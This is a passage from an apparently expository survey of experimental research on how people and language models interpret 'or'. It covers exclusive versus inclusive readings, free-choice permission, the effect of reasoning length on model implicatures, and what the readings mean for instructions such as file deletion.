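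Participants may have understood "or" inclusively and rejected the conclusion only because it left out something they knew. To check this, Noveck and colleagues kept the premises and changed the conclusion to "There is a Q", which also leaves out the R. In two further experiments, 92% of 25 participants and 75% of 20 accepted this conclusion. The check is less convincing than it seems because "There is a Q" is more informative than "There is a Q or an R", so people who dislike vague conclusions had less reason to reject it.

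A second check is better. Participants who knew only that there was a Q or an R judged the conclusion that there was not both a Q and an R. This follows only if "or" is exclusive, and 80% of 25 accepted it. (In a third check, 75% of 20 participants went from "not both" to "There is a Q or an R". That conclusion doesn't follow on either reading, because the blackboard might have neither letter.)

Answers also depended heavily on the kind of sentence that contained the "or". The table compares two groups of 20 people, one of which judged the question and the other the three statements:

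| What participants knew | What they judged | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| There is a Q and an R | "There is a Q or an R" | 25% |
| There is a Q and an R | "Is there a Q or an R?" | 80% |
| "If there is a P or a Q then there is an R", and both P and Q are there, in separate sentences | "There is an R" | 85% |
| The same rule, with "There is a P and a Q" | "There is an R" | 60% |

Turning the conclusion into a question reversed the majority. Inside an "if" clause, most people also read "or" inclusively, though less often when the next sentence contained "and", which invites a comparison with "or". Noveck and colleagues predicted both results from the idea that hearers don't add "not both" where it would make the sentence weaker. Grice's account and the silent "only" account make the same prediction. If "or" always meant "exactly one", the answers would have been the same throughout. Someone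 who believes "or" has two senses could say that people pick the one that suits the sentence, but would then need to explain why they pick the inclusive sense after "if".

In a final experiment, 32 participants answered both versions of the main puzzle, one worded as a question and the other as a statement. On the first version they saw, 69% of those given the question said yes, compared with 13% of those given the statement. But 27 of the 32 gave the same answer to the second version, so people mostly kept their first reading of "or".

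The result for "if" clauses applies fairly directly to conditional instructions. A user who writes "If Dana or Priya replies, close the ticket" presumably wants the ticket closed when both reply. It is less clear whether "or" is inclusive in the main clause, which gives the order. Noveck and colleagues propose that "or" tends to be inclusive wherever a language allows words like "any". English allows "any" in orders such as "Pick any card", so "or" would tend to be inclusive in orders too. But they didn't test an order, and they note that linguists disagree about whether orders count as downward-entailing contexts.

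There is more support for an inclusive reading in requirements. Newstead and two colleagues found in 1984 that people tend to read "or" inclusively in sentences like "Applicants should have a degree or experience in computing", unlike in comparable threats and promises. An applicant with both is welcome, so an assistant told to shortlist applicants "with a degree or five years' experience" should keep those who have both.

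### Does "either" make a difference?

If users wrote "either ... or" when they wanted exactly one option, an assistant could treat "either" as a signal of that meaning. Experimental results conflict on how reliable that signal is.

Nicolae and Sauerland showed participants a sentence such as "Sandy bought a dress or a shirt" and asked how likely the sentence was to suggest that Sandy didn't buy both, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In a later version, participants rated the conclusion that Sandy bought only one of the two, so that the word "and" never appeared.

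| Design | Participants | Mean for "or" | Mean for "either ... or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one form | 80 | 5.67 | 5.77 |
| Each person saw both | 30 | 5.66 | 5.95 |
| Each person saw both, among more unrelated sentences | 40 | 5.66 | 5.89 |
| Each person saw both, with "only one" as the conclusion | 36 | 5.91 | 6.19 |

The gap in the first row is not statistically significant, and the other three are significant but only about a quarter of a point each. Plain "or" was already strongly exclusive, which fits the Strongest Meaning Hypothesis.

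The averages fit less well with Nicolae and Sauerland's explanation for the gap. They propose that hearers stop adding "not both" to plain "or" once they also encounter "either ... or". The rating for plain "or" should then fall, but in the first three rows it barely changes, while the rating for "either ... or" rises. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment, but it looks more as if seeing plain "or" made "either" stand out.

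A later study by Nicolae and colleagues found a difference between the two forms of "or" even though each participant saw only one. They recruited 564 people for a guessing game in English, French, Romanian, Russian or Greek. A character called Henry looks at a picture and guesses what will happen next, for example that a woman "will bring a bouquet or balloons". The next picture shows her with both, and the participant says whether Henry guessed right; "wrong" counts as an exclusive reading.

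The share of exclusive answers for plain "or" ranged from 20% in Romanian to 54% in Greek. For the longer forms, such as "either ... or" and French "soit ... soit", eight of the nine shares fell between 60% and 75%. The longer forms drew reliably more exclusive answers than plain "or" in every language except Greek. In French and Romanian, the two longer forms also differed from each other.

The two studies also found different results for English "or". In one, participants rated the exclusive inference almost 6 out of 7. In the other, participants judged a guess against a picture, and they took plain "or" as exclusive no more than 54% of the time in any language. The rating task shows people the exclusive conclusion, which may suggest an inference they wouldn't otherwise have made. In the guessing game, participants might be generous to Henry because he got both objects right. An assistant's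 situation is more like the guessing game, because nobody shows it the words "not both" before it acts.

These results are awkward for several accounts at once:

- If a longer form literally meant "exactly one", nearly everyone should have said that Henry was wrong. Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues conclude in *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?* (2024), the journal version of the study, that even the most exclusive forms remain ambiguous. (Marathi *ka*, which Kulkarni describes as only exclusive, wasn't among them.)
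- Incompatible disjuncts can't explain the difference between short and long forms. The bouquet and the balloons are equally compatible whichever form Henry uses.
- The conversational account needs a hearer who thinks that Henry has a view on whether the woman will bring both. Henry is only guessing, so it isn't obvious why the hearer would think so. A silent "only" doesn't require this assumption, but Spector's claim that it is compulsory with longer forms doesn't fit rates of 60 to 75% unless it can do something other than exclude "both".

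The averages also don't show whether each participant was consistent. A rate of 50% could mean that every participant treated "or" as exclusive about half the time, or that half of them always did and the other half never did. In the second case, an assistant that learned how a particular user writes could do much better than one that relied on the average.

A companion experiment with 533 people tested a different inference, that nothing happens beyond the two options mentioned. The final picture showed one of the two objects and a third that Henry hadn't mentioned. For 13 of the 14 forms, only 10 to 40% of answers were that Henry had guessed wrong. So people were more willing to rule out both objects together than an extra one. In Ariel and Mauri's recordings, speakers who used "either ... or" were more often concerned with ruling out everything else. An extra object would matter more in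 an instruction. If a user asks for the report to go to Dana or Priya and the assistant sends it to Dana and Sam, the user will object whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive, because nobody asked for Sam to have it.

### Training people to say "not both"

Since people can read the same "or" in two ways, an experimenter can try to push them toward one. Bade and colleagues did this to find out whether people who learn to read "or" exclusively are learning a second meaning for the word or a general habit of adding "and nothing else".

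The first experiment recruited 199 people. Participants judged predictions such as "The triangle or the square is red" against pictures of shapes. When both shapes were red, some participants received feedback that the prediction was accurate, and others that it was inaccurate. Two further groups had similar training on sentences without "or", such as "The triangle is red", which may or may not imply that nothing else in the picture is red.

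All of them then judged a kind of sentence they hadn't seen in training: "The triangle and the circle are red, or else the square is." Suppose that the triangle and the square are red and the circle isn't. The table compares two ways of making the sentence exclusive:

| Reading | First half | Second half | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "or" is xor | "The triangle and the circle are red" is false | "The square is red" is true | true |
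| A silent "only" on each half | "Only the triangle and the circle are red" is false | "Only the square is red" is false, because the triangle is red too | false |

Someone who had merely learned to treat "or" as xor should accept this picture. Someone who had learned to add "only" should reject it.

After exclusive training on the simple "or" sentences, people became more likely to strengthen the complex ones too, and after inclusive training they became less likely to. Bade and colleagues conclude that they had taught participants an abstract strategy, which is evidence against the view that "or" merely has a second sense. The result is compatible with both accounts that invoke strengthening. The silent "only" produces the strong reading directly, and a version of the conversational account that considers the whole sentence can derive it too.

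A second experiment found that training could also carry over between "or" sentences and sentences like "The triangle is red", but only when the alternatives that participants hadn't trained on were salient enough. The paper tentatively suggests that partly different mechanisms are involved.

Because the participants got feedback, the experiment is weak evidence of which reading they would have chosen without it. Earlier studies found that milder influences also affect how people interpret words, at least words other than "or". As Bade and colleagues report, Alice Rees and Lewis Bott found in 2018 that merely seeing "all" made people more likely to read "some" as "not all". Two years later, Brandon Waldon and Judith Degen found that this reading became less common when "only some" was also available, presumably because a speaker who meant "not all" could have said so. If "or" works the same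 way, a user who writes "only one of these" in one instruction and plain "or" in the next gives the assistant some reason to read the plain "or" inclusively.

### Experiments on permission

The participants in these experiments judged sentences containing "or" but did not have to carry out orders containing it. Permissions are closer to what an assistant receives. Experiments on permissions test whether free choice (the inference that each option is allowed) is an implicature like "not both".

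In *An experimental investigation of implicature and homogeneity approaches to free choice*, Tieu, Bill and Romoli looked for a situation in which the theories disagree. Suppose Angie is allowed to buy the boat but not the car. Is it true that she is allowed to buy the boat or the car? Is it true that she is *not* allowed to buy the boat or the car?

On the implicature account, the first sentence is literally true but misleading, and the second is plainly false. The main rival in the study is a theory by Simon Goldstein, on which the first sentence literally means that each purchase is allowed. On this theory, both sentences also presuppose that the two purchases have the same status, so either Angie may make each purchase or she may make neither. Linguists call this assumption homogeneity. It fails when only the boat is allowed, and neither sentence is then true or false.

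| Sentence | Situation | If free choice is an implicature | On Goldstein's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Angie bought the boat or the car" | She bought both | True but misleading | True but misleading |
| "Angie didn't buy the boat or the car" | She bought both | False | False |
| "Angie is allowed to buy the boat or the car" | Only the boat is allowed | True but misleading | Neither true nor false |
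| "Angie is not allowed to buy the boat or the car" | Only the boat is allowed | False | Neither true nor false |

If free choice is an implicature, adding "not" should change people's judgements of the permission and the purchase in the same way. To detect a difference, Tieu and colleagues gave participants three possible answers, because participants choosing only between "true" and "false" could not indicate "neither".

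In all four experiments, "not" affected free choice differently from ordinary implicatures. The first compared free choice with the "not both" inference from plain "or". The second and third compared it with the inference from "Angie is allowed to buy the boat" to "She isn't required to". The last tested free choice with permission to buy "any" of several foods and compared it with the implicature of "some". The results are a problem for the implicature account and for Barker's logic. Barker builds free choice into the literal meaning but derives the full ban from Gricean reasoning, so the positive sentence should be false and the negative one only misleading. Tieu and colleagues point out that Aloni's logic makes predictions similar to Goldstein's.

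The evidence isn't conclusive. An in-between answer could mean that a sentence is neither true nor false, or that it is true but misleading, and Tieu and colleagues had to control for difficulties in interpreting the task. They also describe a way to amend the implicature account to fit the results. Emmanuel Chemla and Lewis Bott found in 2014 that people's response times for free choice follow a different pattern from those for "some", but both could still be implicatures. The difference may arise because a hearer has to think of the word "all" to get "not all" from "some", whereas the alternatives needed for free choice are already in the sentence.

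The difference would matter if a user told an assistant "You may send the report to Dana or Priya" and the assistant then discovered a company rule against sending reports to Priya. If free choice is an implicature, the user has said something true, and the permission to send the report to Dana stands. On Goldstein's theory, the user wrongly assumed that Dana and Priya had the same status. The user may not have known about the rule, and the assistant has more reason to wonder whether it applies to Dana too.

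## How language models read "or"

Language models, like people, differ in how they read the same "or". A single model can also read the same sentence differently depending on how long it reasons before answering. Many recent models write out this reasoning, which developers call thinking, and users can often shorten it or switch it off.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and seven closed ones. They kept each model's weights the same, varied only the amount of thinking, and recorded which reading of "or" its answers matched. With more thinking, most of the models gave fewer "not both" answers.

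### The effect of thinking time

The items with "or" come from IMPPRES, a public collection of sentence pairs for testing implicatures. In the paper's example, which uses "some", a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and a second statement reads "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". The model must answer Yes or No to the question "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" Yes is the pragmatic answer, because it includes the implicature, and No is the literal one. For "or", a similar pair would be "Dana or Priya called" and "Dana and Priya didn't both call".

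The researchers also collected free-form answers, but no AI rater could reliably classify them as pragmatic or literal, so the main results are based on forced-choice answers.

Each model answered the same items without thinking and then with as much thinking as it produced by itself, up to 8,192 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If R is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading, the effect of thinking is

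ΔR = R(full thinking) − R(no thinking)

Reasoning can't be turned off in some models, so the table compares those models at their lowest and highest effort settings. Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gpt-oss is one from OpenAI.

| Model | Comparison | Change on "some" (points) | Change on "or" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No thinking to full thinking | −28.2 | −36.4 |
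| Qwen3-14B | No thinking to full thinking | −21.8 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | No thinking to full thinking | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal to high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |

The share of pragmatic answers on "or" fell from 37.4% to 1.0% for Qwen3-8B and from about 56% to 8% for Qwen3-32B. The open models' figures come from only about 30 items per word, but a repeat with 300 items gave similar drops on "or", of 37.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 52.7 for Qwen3-32B.

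Of the 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on "some", on "or" or on both. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when the answers were Yes and No. Not all of those 30 changed much on "or". OLMo-3-32B-Think, for example, lost 11.5 points on "some" but only 1 point on "or".

Thinking didn't make the models worse at understanding speakers in general. One set of items tested whether they could interpret indirect answers. For example, when a person is asked whether they want a new challenge and replies that they have been bored at work, the model has to work out that this means yes. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this set by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested became significantly less accurate.

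### What counts as a literal answer

The scores combine several kinds of sentence pair, and a literal answer doesn't always show a failure to see what the speaker meant. In one printed item, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Yes counts as the pragmatic answer, since "some" implicates "not all", but No is also sensible. The equivalent question for "or" would be whether someone who says that Dana and Priya called believes it is false that Dana or Priya called.

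Combining the pairs can also hide opposite effects. In Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, thinking lowered the pragmatic score on "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, but raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was negative.

The size of a drop is therefore hard to interpret, but the share of pragmatic answers after thinking is more informative. If only 1% of Qwen3-8B's answers on "or" are pragmatic, it must be answering literally for nearly every kind of pair, including the simple ones.

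A model that tends to answer No in general could also seem to read "or" literally. To check for this, Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that No became the pragmatic answer. Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate then rose with thinking, by 22.7 points from almost zero, so its original drop partly reflects the question's wording. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, GPT-5 answered Yes more often with more reasoning effort, which should have raised its pragmatic score on the original question.

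In another version, instead of answering Yes or No, the model assumes that the first sentence is true and decides whether the second must be true, must be false, or could be either. With thinking, the pragmatic reading of "or" still fell, by 13.8 points in Qwen3-8B, 19.7 in Qwen3-32B and 11.2 in GPT-5, though by only 0.9 in gpt-oss-20b. This version avoids the problem with Yes and No but creates another, because what "must" be true is a question about entailment. On Grice's account, "it could be either" is therefore the correct answer.

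The experiment also has no human participants, so we can't tell how often people would give the pragmatic answer to these items. A rate near 1% is low compared with the human rates in Nicolae and colleagues' guessing game, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model that has finished thinking gives only its final reading. To find out when the reading changes, the researchers interrupted the reasoning:

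1. The model writes out its full reasoning for an item.
2. The researchers keep only the beginning of that text, from nothing at all up to the first 2,048 tokens.
3. They add the marker that normally ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer at once.
4. They repeat this with longer and longer beginnings and compare the answers.

In Qwen3-8B, the pragmatic reading of "or" rose by 16.9 percentage points over the first 128 tokens and then fell. In Qwen3-14B, it rose by 18.8 points over the same stretch and then fell to 0.3%. The paper *Entertain, then Cancel* is named after this pattern. But some models showed no early rise. In Qwen3-32B, the pragmatic reading only declined, mostly after the first 128 tokens. In Skywork-OR1, it dropped from 75.8% to 45.5% within 32 tokens and then stayed level.

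Limiting how long the model can think in the first place gives similar results. Compared with no thinking, a limit of 128 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic reading of "or" by 4 points, while limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens lowered it by 15.2 and 31.3 points.

These answers show what a model outputs after a given piece of text, which may not match any interpretation it had reached by then. Interrupting the reasoning may itself affect the answer. For example, Qwen3.5 models gave many more pragmatic answers about pairs such as "good" and "excellent" after 32 to 64 tokens, but the probabilities of the two answers barely changed, and the literal one remained more likely.

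Because averages could also rise and fall without any single piece of reasoning doing so, the researchers followed individual items. Across the Qwen3 models and both words, 41% to 68% of the reasoning texts gave a pragmatic answer at some early point and a literal one at the end. These figures probably overstate the pattern, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight points was enough to count, and the models' answers vary somewhat at random.

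Words like "technically" or "strictly speaking" came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B texts where the reading of "or" changed, but they appeared in 39.1% of the texts where it didn't. The researchers had predicted that the change would come when the model wrote such words.

The first sentence of a model's reasoning affects how it reads "or". When the researchers began Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its rate of pragmatic readings after full thinking rose from 1.0% to 15.2%. An equally long sentence about careful step-by-step reasoning left the rate at 1.0%, and one about what the words strictly entail raised it to 4.0%. For Qwen3-32B, the sentence about intention raised the rate from 8.1% to 26.3%. Both models remained well below their rates without thinking.

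### The effect of training

Developers train a model in stages. A base model first learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, which may include written-out reasoning. Preference tuning then trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers expected the literal reading to appear during reinforcement learning, because checking exactly what follows from what helps the model earn those rewards.

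They tested saved versions of several models from different stages, using a fixed prompt with four worked examples and no thinking. The table gives the results for "or":

| Model | Stage | Pragmatic reading of "or" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Think | Base model | 74.7% |
| | After fine-tuning on reasoning | 50.5% |
| | After preference tuning | 48.5% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 42.4% |
| OLMo-3, trained differently | Base model, then reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 77.8% |
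| Tülu-3 | After fine-tuning | 5.1% |
| | After preference tuning | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 7.1% |
| | After fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 65.7% |

In OLMo-3, most of the fall in pragmatic readings came when the model was trained to imitate written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the same base model, didn't reduce them. But training on written reasoning can't be a general explanation, because it greatly increased pragmatic readings in Qwen2.5. In Tülu-3, preference tuning reduced pragmatic readings of "some" from 46.2% to 14.1%, but readings of "or" were already almost entirely literal.

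### Models that go the other way

DeepSeek-V4, an open model from another Chinese company, became more pragmatic about "some" with thinking turned on, by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version. On "or" the increases were only 1.9 and 4.4 points, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers tested these models only with Yes/No questions, so the increases could be partly due to the models answering Yes more often.

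That habit explains much of the result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the Yes/No format, thinking raised its pragmatic score by 21.2 points on "some" and by 10.6 points on "or", though the increase on "or" is statistically uncertain. In the three-way format, thinking lowered its score on "or" by 15.6 points. Thinking also made Sonnet answer Yes more often when the speaker's sentence was missing, and lowered its pragmatic score when No was the pragmatic answer. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same checks suggest a small but real increase in pragmatic answers to the Yes/No questions and almost no change in the three-way format.

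A single model can also handle "some" and "or" differently. More effort lowered GPT-5.4's rate of pragmatic readings of "or" by 20 points but hardly changed its reading of "some". The experiment didn't test GPT-6, which the researchers used only to label a sample of answers.

Sonnet's reversal isn't unusual for this kind of test. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares asking a model whether an inference holds with measuring the probability the model assigns to the inferred sentence. It tested small models on pairs like "good" and "excellent", and scores from the two methods were only weakly related. Qwen2 models scored very badly on the probability measure and in some cases almost perfectly when they had to choose between two sentences. A single percentage for how a model reads "or" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question was used to get it.

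### Obligations and permissions

The same preference for standard logic appears when "or" follows "ought" or "may". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, by Kentaro Ozeki and colleagues at Keio University, covers Ross's paradox and free choice, two cases where standard logic and everyday reasoning disagree.

The study compared four open reasoning models with three that aren't trained to think before answering. It tested those three both with and without a request to reason step by step. There were 20 problems for each pattern, and the possible answers were yes, no and undetermined. The table shows how often the models agreed with the everyday answer:

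| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Other models, step by step | Other models, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You ought to recycle the bottle", so "you ought to recycle it or incinerate it" | No | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| "You may have cake or fruit", so "you may have cake" | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| "It might be raining or snowing", so "it might be raining" | Yes | 58.8% | 96.7% | 100% |

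A general tendency to answer yes, or to answer no, can't explain the reasoning models' results in the first two rows. They mostly accepted Ross's inference and mostly did not accept free choice about permission, which matches standard logic in both cases. The last column is more ambiguous, because a model that said yes to almost everything would also do badly on the first row and well on the other two. These models did reject some bad inferences, though, such as the step from "it must be raining or snowing" to "it must be raining".

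The step-by-step models did better on Ross's pattern. In a printed example, one model's reasoning starts with the rule that "P" implies "P or Q" in logic, but then rejects the inference about the bottle because the second sentence adds an action that the first did not support. This is close to Aloni and Ciardelli's point that "or" in orders offers options.

The researchers chose the everyday answers themselves, based on the literature, and they say it is an open question how well individual items match people's judgements. Other experiments provide plenty of evidence that people draw the free choice inference. But a low score on Ross's pattern shows only that a model's answers differ from most philosophers' intuitions about it.

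Telling a model which kind of reasoning to use helps, but not equally for formal logic and everyday reasoning. Ozeki and colleagues scored models from +1, for always following formal logic where it conflicts with everyday reasoning, to −1, for always following everyday reasoning. With no special instruction, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.75. An instruction to consider what people would naturally infer lowered its score to about zero, and an instruction to use strict formal logic raised it to 0.97. The instruction to consider natural inferences lowered olmo-3.1-32b-think's score from 0.36 to −0.50.

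### Withdrawing an inference

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models drop an implicature when the speaker says something that conflicts with it. Its 46 scalar items all use "some" and "all", so the results apply to "or" only by analogy.

In the item "Some places nail them for tax", the speaker later adds "I think they all do that now". The model is asked whether "Not all places nail them for tax" is true, with and without the addition. It counts as recognising the implicature if "true" is its more probable answer without the addition, and as recognising the cancellation if the addition makes "true" less probable.

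Several models matched people on recognising the implicature, but a control experiment weakens the evidence that they understood it. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every scalar item right even when the researchers removed the speaker's remark. "Not all places do this" is likely to be true of most practices, so the models didn't need to interpret "some" to answer correctly. A test of "or" could have the same weakness if the options it joins are rarely true together.

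When Kou and colleagues ran these items on Qwen3-8B, full thinking lowered its recognition of the implicature from 100% to 65.2% but raised its recognition of the cancellation from 46.4% to 94.2%. If "or" works the same way, a thinking assistant would be less likely to infer "not both" and more likely to drop that inference when the user says both would be fine.

But users may only hint at this, for example by mentioning that Dana and Priya are both on the committee. Hints were much harder for the models. In one item from a real telephone conversation, a speaker says they live near a golf course, which suggests that they play there, then adds that the house is taking up their time, which makes that less likely. Such items show how models handle indirect corrections, although the inferences aren't scalar implicatures. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that people both drew the inference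 and revised it in 72% of these items, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen3-32B with thinking. GPT-5.4 kept its original judgement 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but when it had to draw the inference and then weaken it, it succeeded only 32% of the time.

### Reading "or" as "and"

Models can also read "or" as "and", which is wrong under both the inclusive and the exclusive reading. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, studied searches such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A language model read a description of each candidate and judged whether it fitted the search. Looking through the answers, the researchers noticed that models tended to make this mistake, rejecting suitable candidates because they didn't meet both conditions, as if a museum had to be in both Paris and Amsterdam.

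The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the relevant comparison used two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But the mistake matters especially for instructions, because the "or" here describes what the user wants to find. An assistant that made this mistake with "Delete every file that is a draft or a duplicate" would delete only the files that are both. The inclusive and exclusive readings would each require it to delete a draft that isn't a duplicate.

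OrLog avoids the problem by asking the model about only one condition at a time. The model estimates how plausible it is that the museum is in Paris and how plausible it is that it is in Amsterdam, and a program combines the estimates. If the estimates are p and q and the program treats them as independent, the score for "or" is p + q − pq. With 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Amsterdam, this gives 0.91, whereas "and" would give 0.09. The formula uses inclusive "or", so candidates that meet both conditions also count.

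With Llama-3.3-70B and one of the search engines tested, the first result was correct for 30.8% of searches, up from 26.3% when the model judged each search as a whole. The improvement was largest for simple searches with "or" and negligible for searches that used only "and". This fits the researchers' observation, but the ranking could have improved for other reasons.

### Are models evidence about human meaning?

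Language models learn from what people write, so how they read "or" might seem to reveal how people use the word. If it did, a model could help settle whether "not both" is an implicature.

Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, were early to explore this idea, though they didn't test "not both". They tested the ignorance inference, free choice, and the inference from "Every box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" to the conclusion that some boxes contain blue balls and some contain yellow ones. (A 2021 paper by Li, Schuster and Degen had already used neural networks to predict the step from "or" to "not both".)

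The models read descriptions of three open boxes and a closed box with the same contents as one of the open ones, then judged remarks about the boxes. People had already done the same task with pictures. The best models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b, reproduced much of the human pattern, including a large gap between these inferences and an ordinary scalar implicature. But in one experiment, GPT-3.5 got only 72% of the control questions right, compared with 95% for people.

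Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore suggest that before linguists rely on a model, they check that it behaves consistently across related inferences and does well on control questions. They also suggest looking at the whole range of its answers and checking whether larger models improve in a way that resembles how children learn.

Today's models don't clearly meet the first condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reverses its answer when asked about the same inference in a different way, and GPT-5.4 becomes more literal about "or" but not about "some". Training can also change how a model reads "or" without any change in English usage. OLMo-3's rate of pragmatic readings fell from 75% to 42% between its first and last training stages. Using base models wouldn't avoid this problem, since the base Qwen2.5-7B gave the pragmatic reading only 7% of the time on the same test.

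Extra time also affects models differently from people. People who have to answer quickly, or while remembering something else, are less likely to reject "Some elephants are mammals", which suggests that inferring "not all" takes them some effort, though other experiments contradict this. Most of the models stop making the inference when they reason for longer. Kou and colleagues say this fits the view that implicatures arise by default and that people cancel them later, but they do not claim that the models have the same mental processes as people.

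Another of their tests gives the strongest reason for doubt. On Grice's account, the hearer should infer "not all" only if the speaker is in a position to know. A panel of annotators followed this rule in all 24 scenarios they judged, calling "some" misleading when the speaker had checked every object and fine when the speaker hadn't. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between the two situations. Only gpt-oss-120b's answers depended much on what the speaker knew, and they did so less at high effort than at low. A model can therefore give the pragmatic answer without the reasoning Grice described, so its answers can't show that people reason that way.

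### From judging statements to following instructions

In all of these experiments, the models judged sentences or search results. None of the experiments tested what a model does when given an instruction containing "or", so an assistant's behaviour can only be inferred from these results.

The shift toward the literal reading might also go unnoticed, because sending the report to Dana alone satisfies both readings. A model that no longer infers "not both" would still need a reason to send a second copy.

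For orders, the literal answer may even be better, since a user who writes "or" instead of "and" shows only that they don't require both. The shift towards inclusive "or" would also help with descriptions such as "every file that is a draft or a duplicate".

When the user wants only one option, such as the nine o'clock or the ten o'clock train, the assistant can often infer this from the situation. Thinking improved the models' understanding of indirect answers, which also depends on context, so a thinking assistant might no longer infer "not both" from the word "or" and still avoid booking both trains. It would have less context to rely on if told "Send the report to Dana or Priya".

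## What the two readings cost in written tasks

Suppose a user types "Delete every file that is encrypted or older than a year". The folder holds 18 files that are encrypted but recent, 28 that are old but not encrypted, and 12 that are both. On the inclusive reading, the assistant deletes all 58 of these files. On the exclusive reading, it deletes 46 and keeps the 12 that are both.

The number of files deleted under the two readings always differs by the size of the overlap. If A is the set of encrypted files and B the set of old ones, the system deletes |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B| files under the inclusive reading and |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B| under the exclusive reading. If no encrypted file were old, it would delete the same 70 files under both.

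An assistant could also misread the instruction in other ways:

| What the assistant deletes | Files deleted |
|---|---|
| Files that meet at least one condition (inclusive) | 58 |
| Files that meet exactly one condition (exclusive) | 46 |
| Files that meet both conditions, as if "or" were "and" | 12 |
| All the encrypted files or all the old ones, whichever it picks | 30 or 40 |

The last row comes from contracts. In *Revisiting the Ambiguity of "And" and "Or" in Legal Drafting*, Adams and Kaye (2006) discuss a clause that obliges a company to dismiss another firm's "temporary or part-time employees". The clause could require the company to dismiss everyone in either group, or let it choose which group to dismiss. The words "every file that is" make the second reading unlikely in the user's instruction, but "Delete the encrypted or old files" would allow it more easily.

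### Why the theories delete different files

The description is a downward-entailing context, so the conversational account predicts the inclusive reading. "And" would limit the instruction to the 12 files that meet both conditions, while "or" also covers the 46 that meet only one. The assistant therefore has no reason to infer "not both", and it deletes all 58 files.

The silent "only" leads to the same result, because hearers would leave it out of a description where adding it would weaken the order by reducing the number of files covered from 58 to 46.

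If "or" literally means "exactly one", it also means that inside a description, and the assistant should delete 46 files. Someone who thinks "or" has two senses can say that the user meant the inclusive one. But the assistant can't use that theory to decide what to do until it has determined in some other way which sense the user meant.

Lawyers have argued about the same kind of phrase. Reed Dickerson, who wrote an influential book on legal drafting, thought that "charitable or educational institutions" might leave out an institution that is both. Adams and Kaye find it hard to imagine anyone wanting that. They quote the legal scholar Arthur Leff, who thought any sane interpreter would apply a rule about defendants who are absent, insane or under eighteen to an insane minor.

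Adams and Kaye's explanation is less convincing. They say that the "or" in "temporary or part-time employees" is exclusive, and that whether the phrase covers people who are both doesn't depend on "or". The conversational account explains the same judgement more simply, because it doesn't predict a "not both" inference there.

Deleting too few files is usually easier to fix than deleting too many. If the user wanted 58 files gone and the assistant deleted 46, one more command removes the other 12. If the user wanted to keep those 12 and the assistant deleted all 58, the 12 are lost unless there is a backup. But deleting too few can also do harm. A company that has to erase old customer records by a certain date would miss the deadline for 12 of them.

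The exclusive reading doesn't always delete fewer files. Suppose the folder holds 100 files and the user types "Keep every file that is encrypted or older than a year, and delete the rest". The inclusive reading deletes 42 files and the exclusive reading deletes 54. An assistant that always chose the exclusive reading to be careful would delete the 12 files that are both encrypted and older than a year, which the user almost certainly asked it to keep.

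### Translating "or" into logic

*FOLIO*, a dataset of English reasoning problems, uses "either ... or" for the exclusive meaning and "or", with or without "or both", for the inclusive one. It often leaves out "or both" to keep the sentences natural and relies on language models to work out which meaning applies.

But a dataset like this normally stores one correct formula for each sentence, so a model that chooses a different reading is marked wrong even if that reading is reasonable.

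*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* checked how often sentences were ambiguous in 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. A sentence counted as ambiguous if it had more than one defensible formula and the formulas weren't equivalent. Two reviewers with training in logic each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They initially disagreed about ambiguity for 10.2% of the FOLIO items and 13% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion.

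| | FOLIO (275 items) | MALLS (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| Ambiguous English | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| Both problems | 37 (13.5%) | 19 (19%) |

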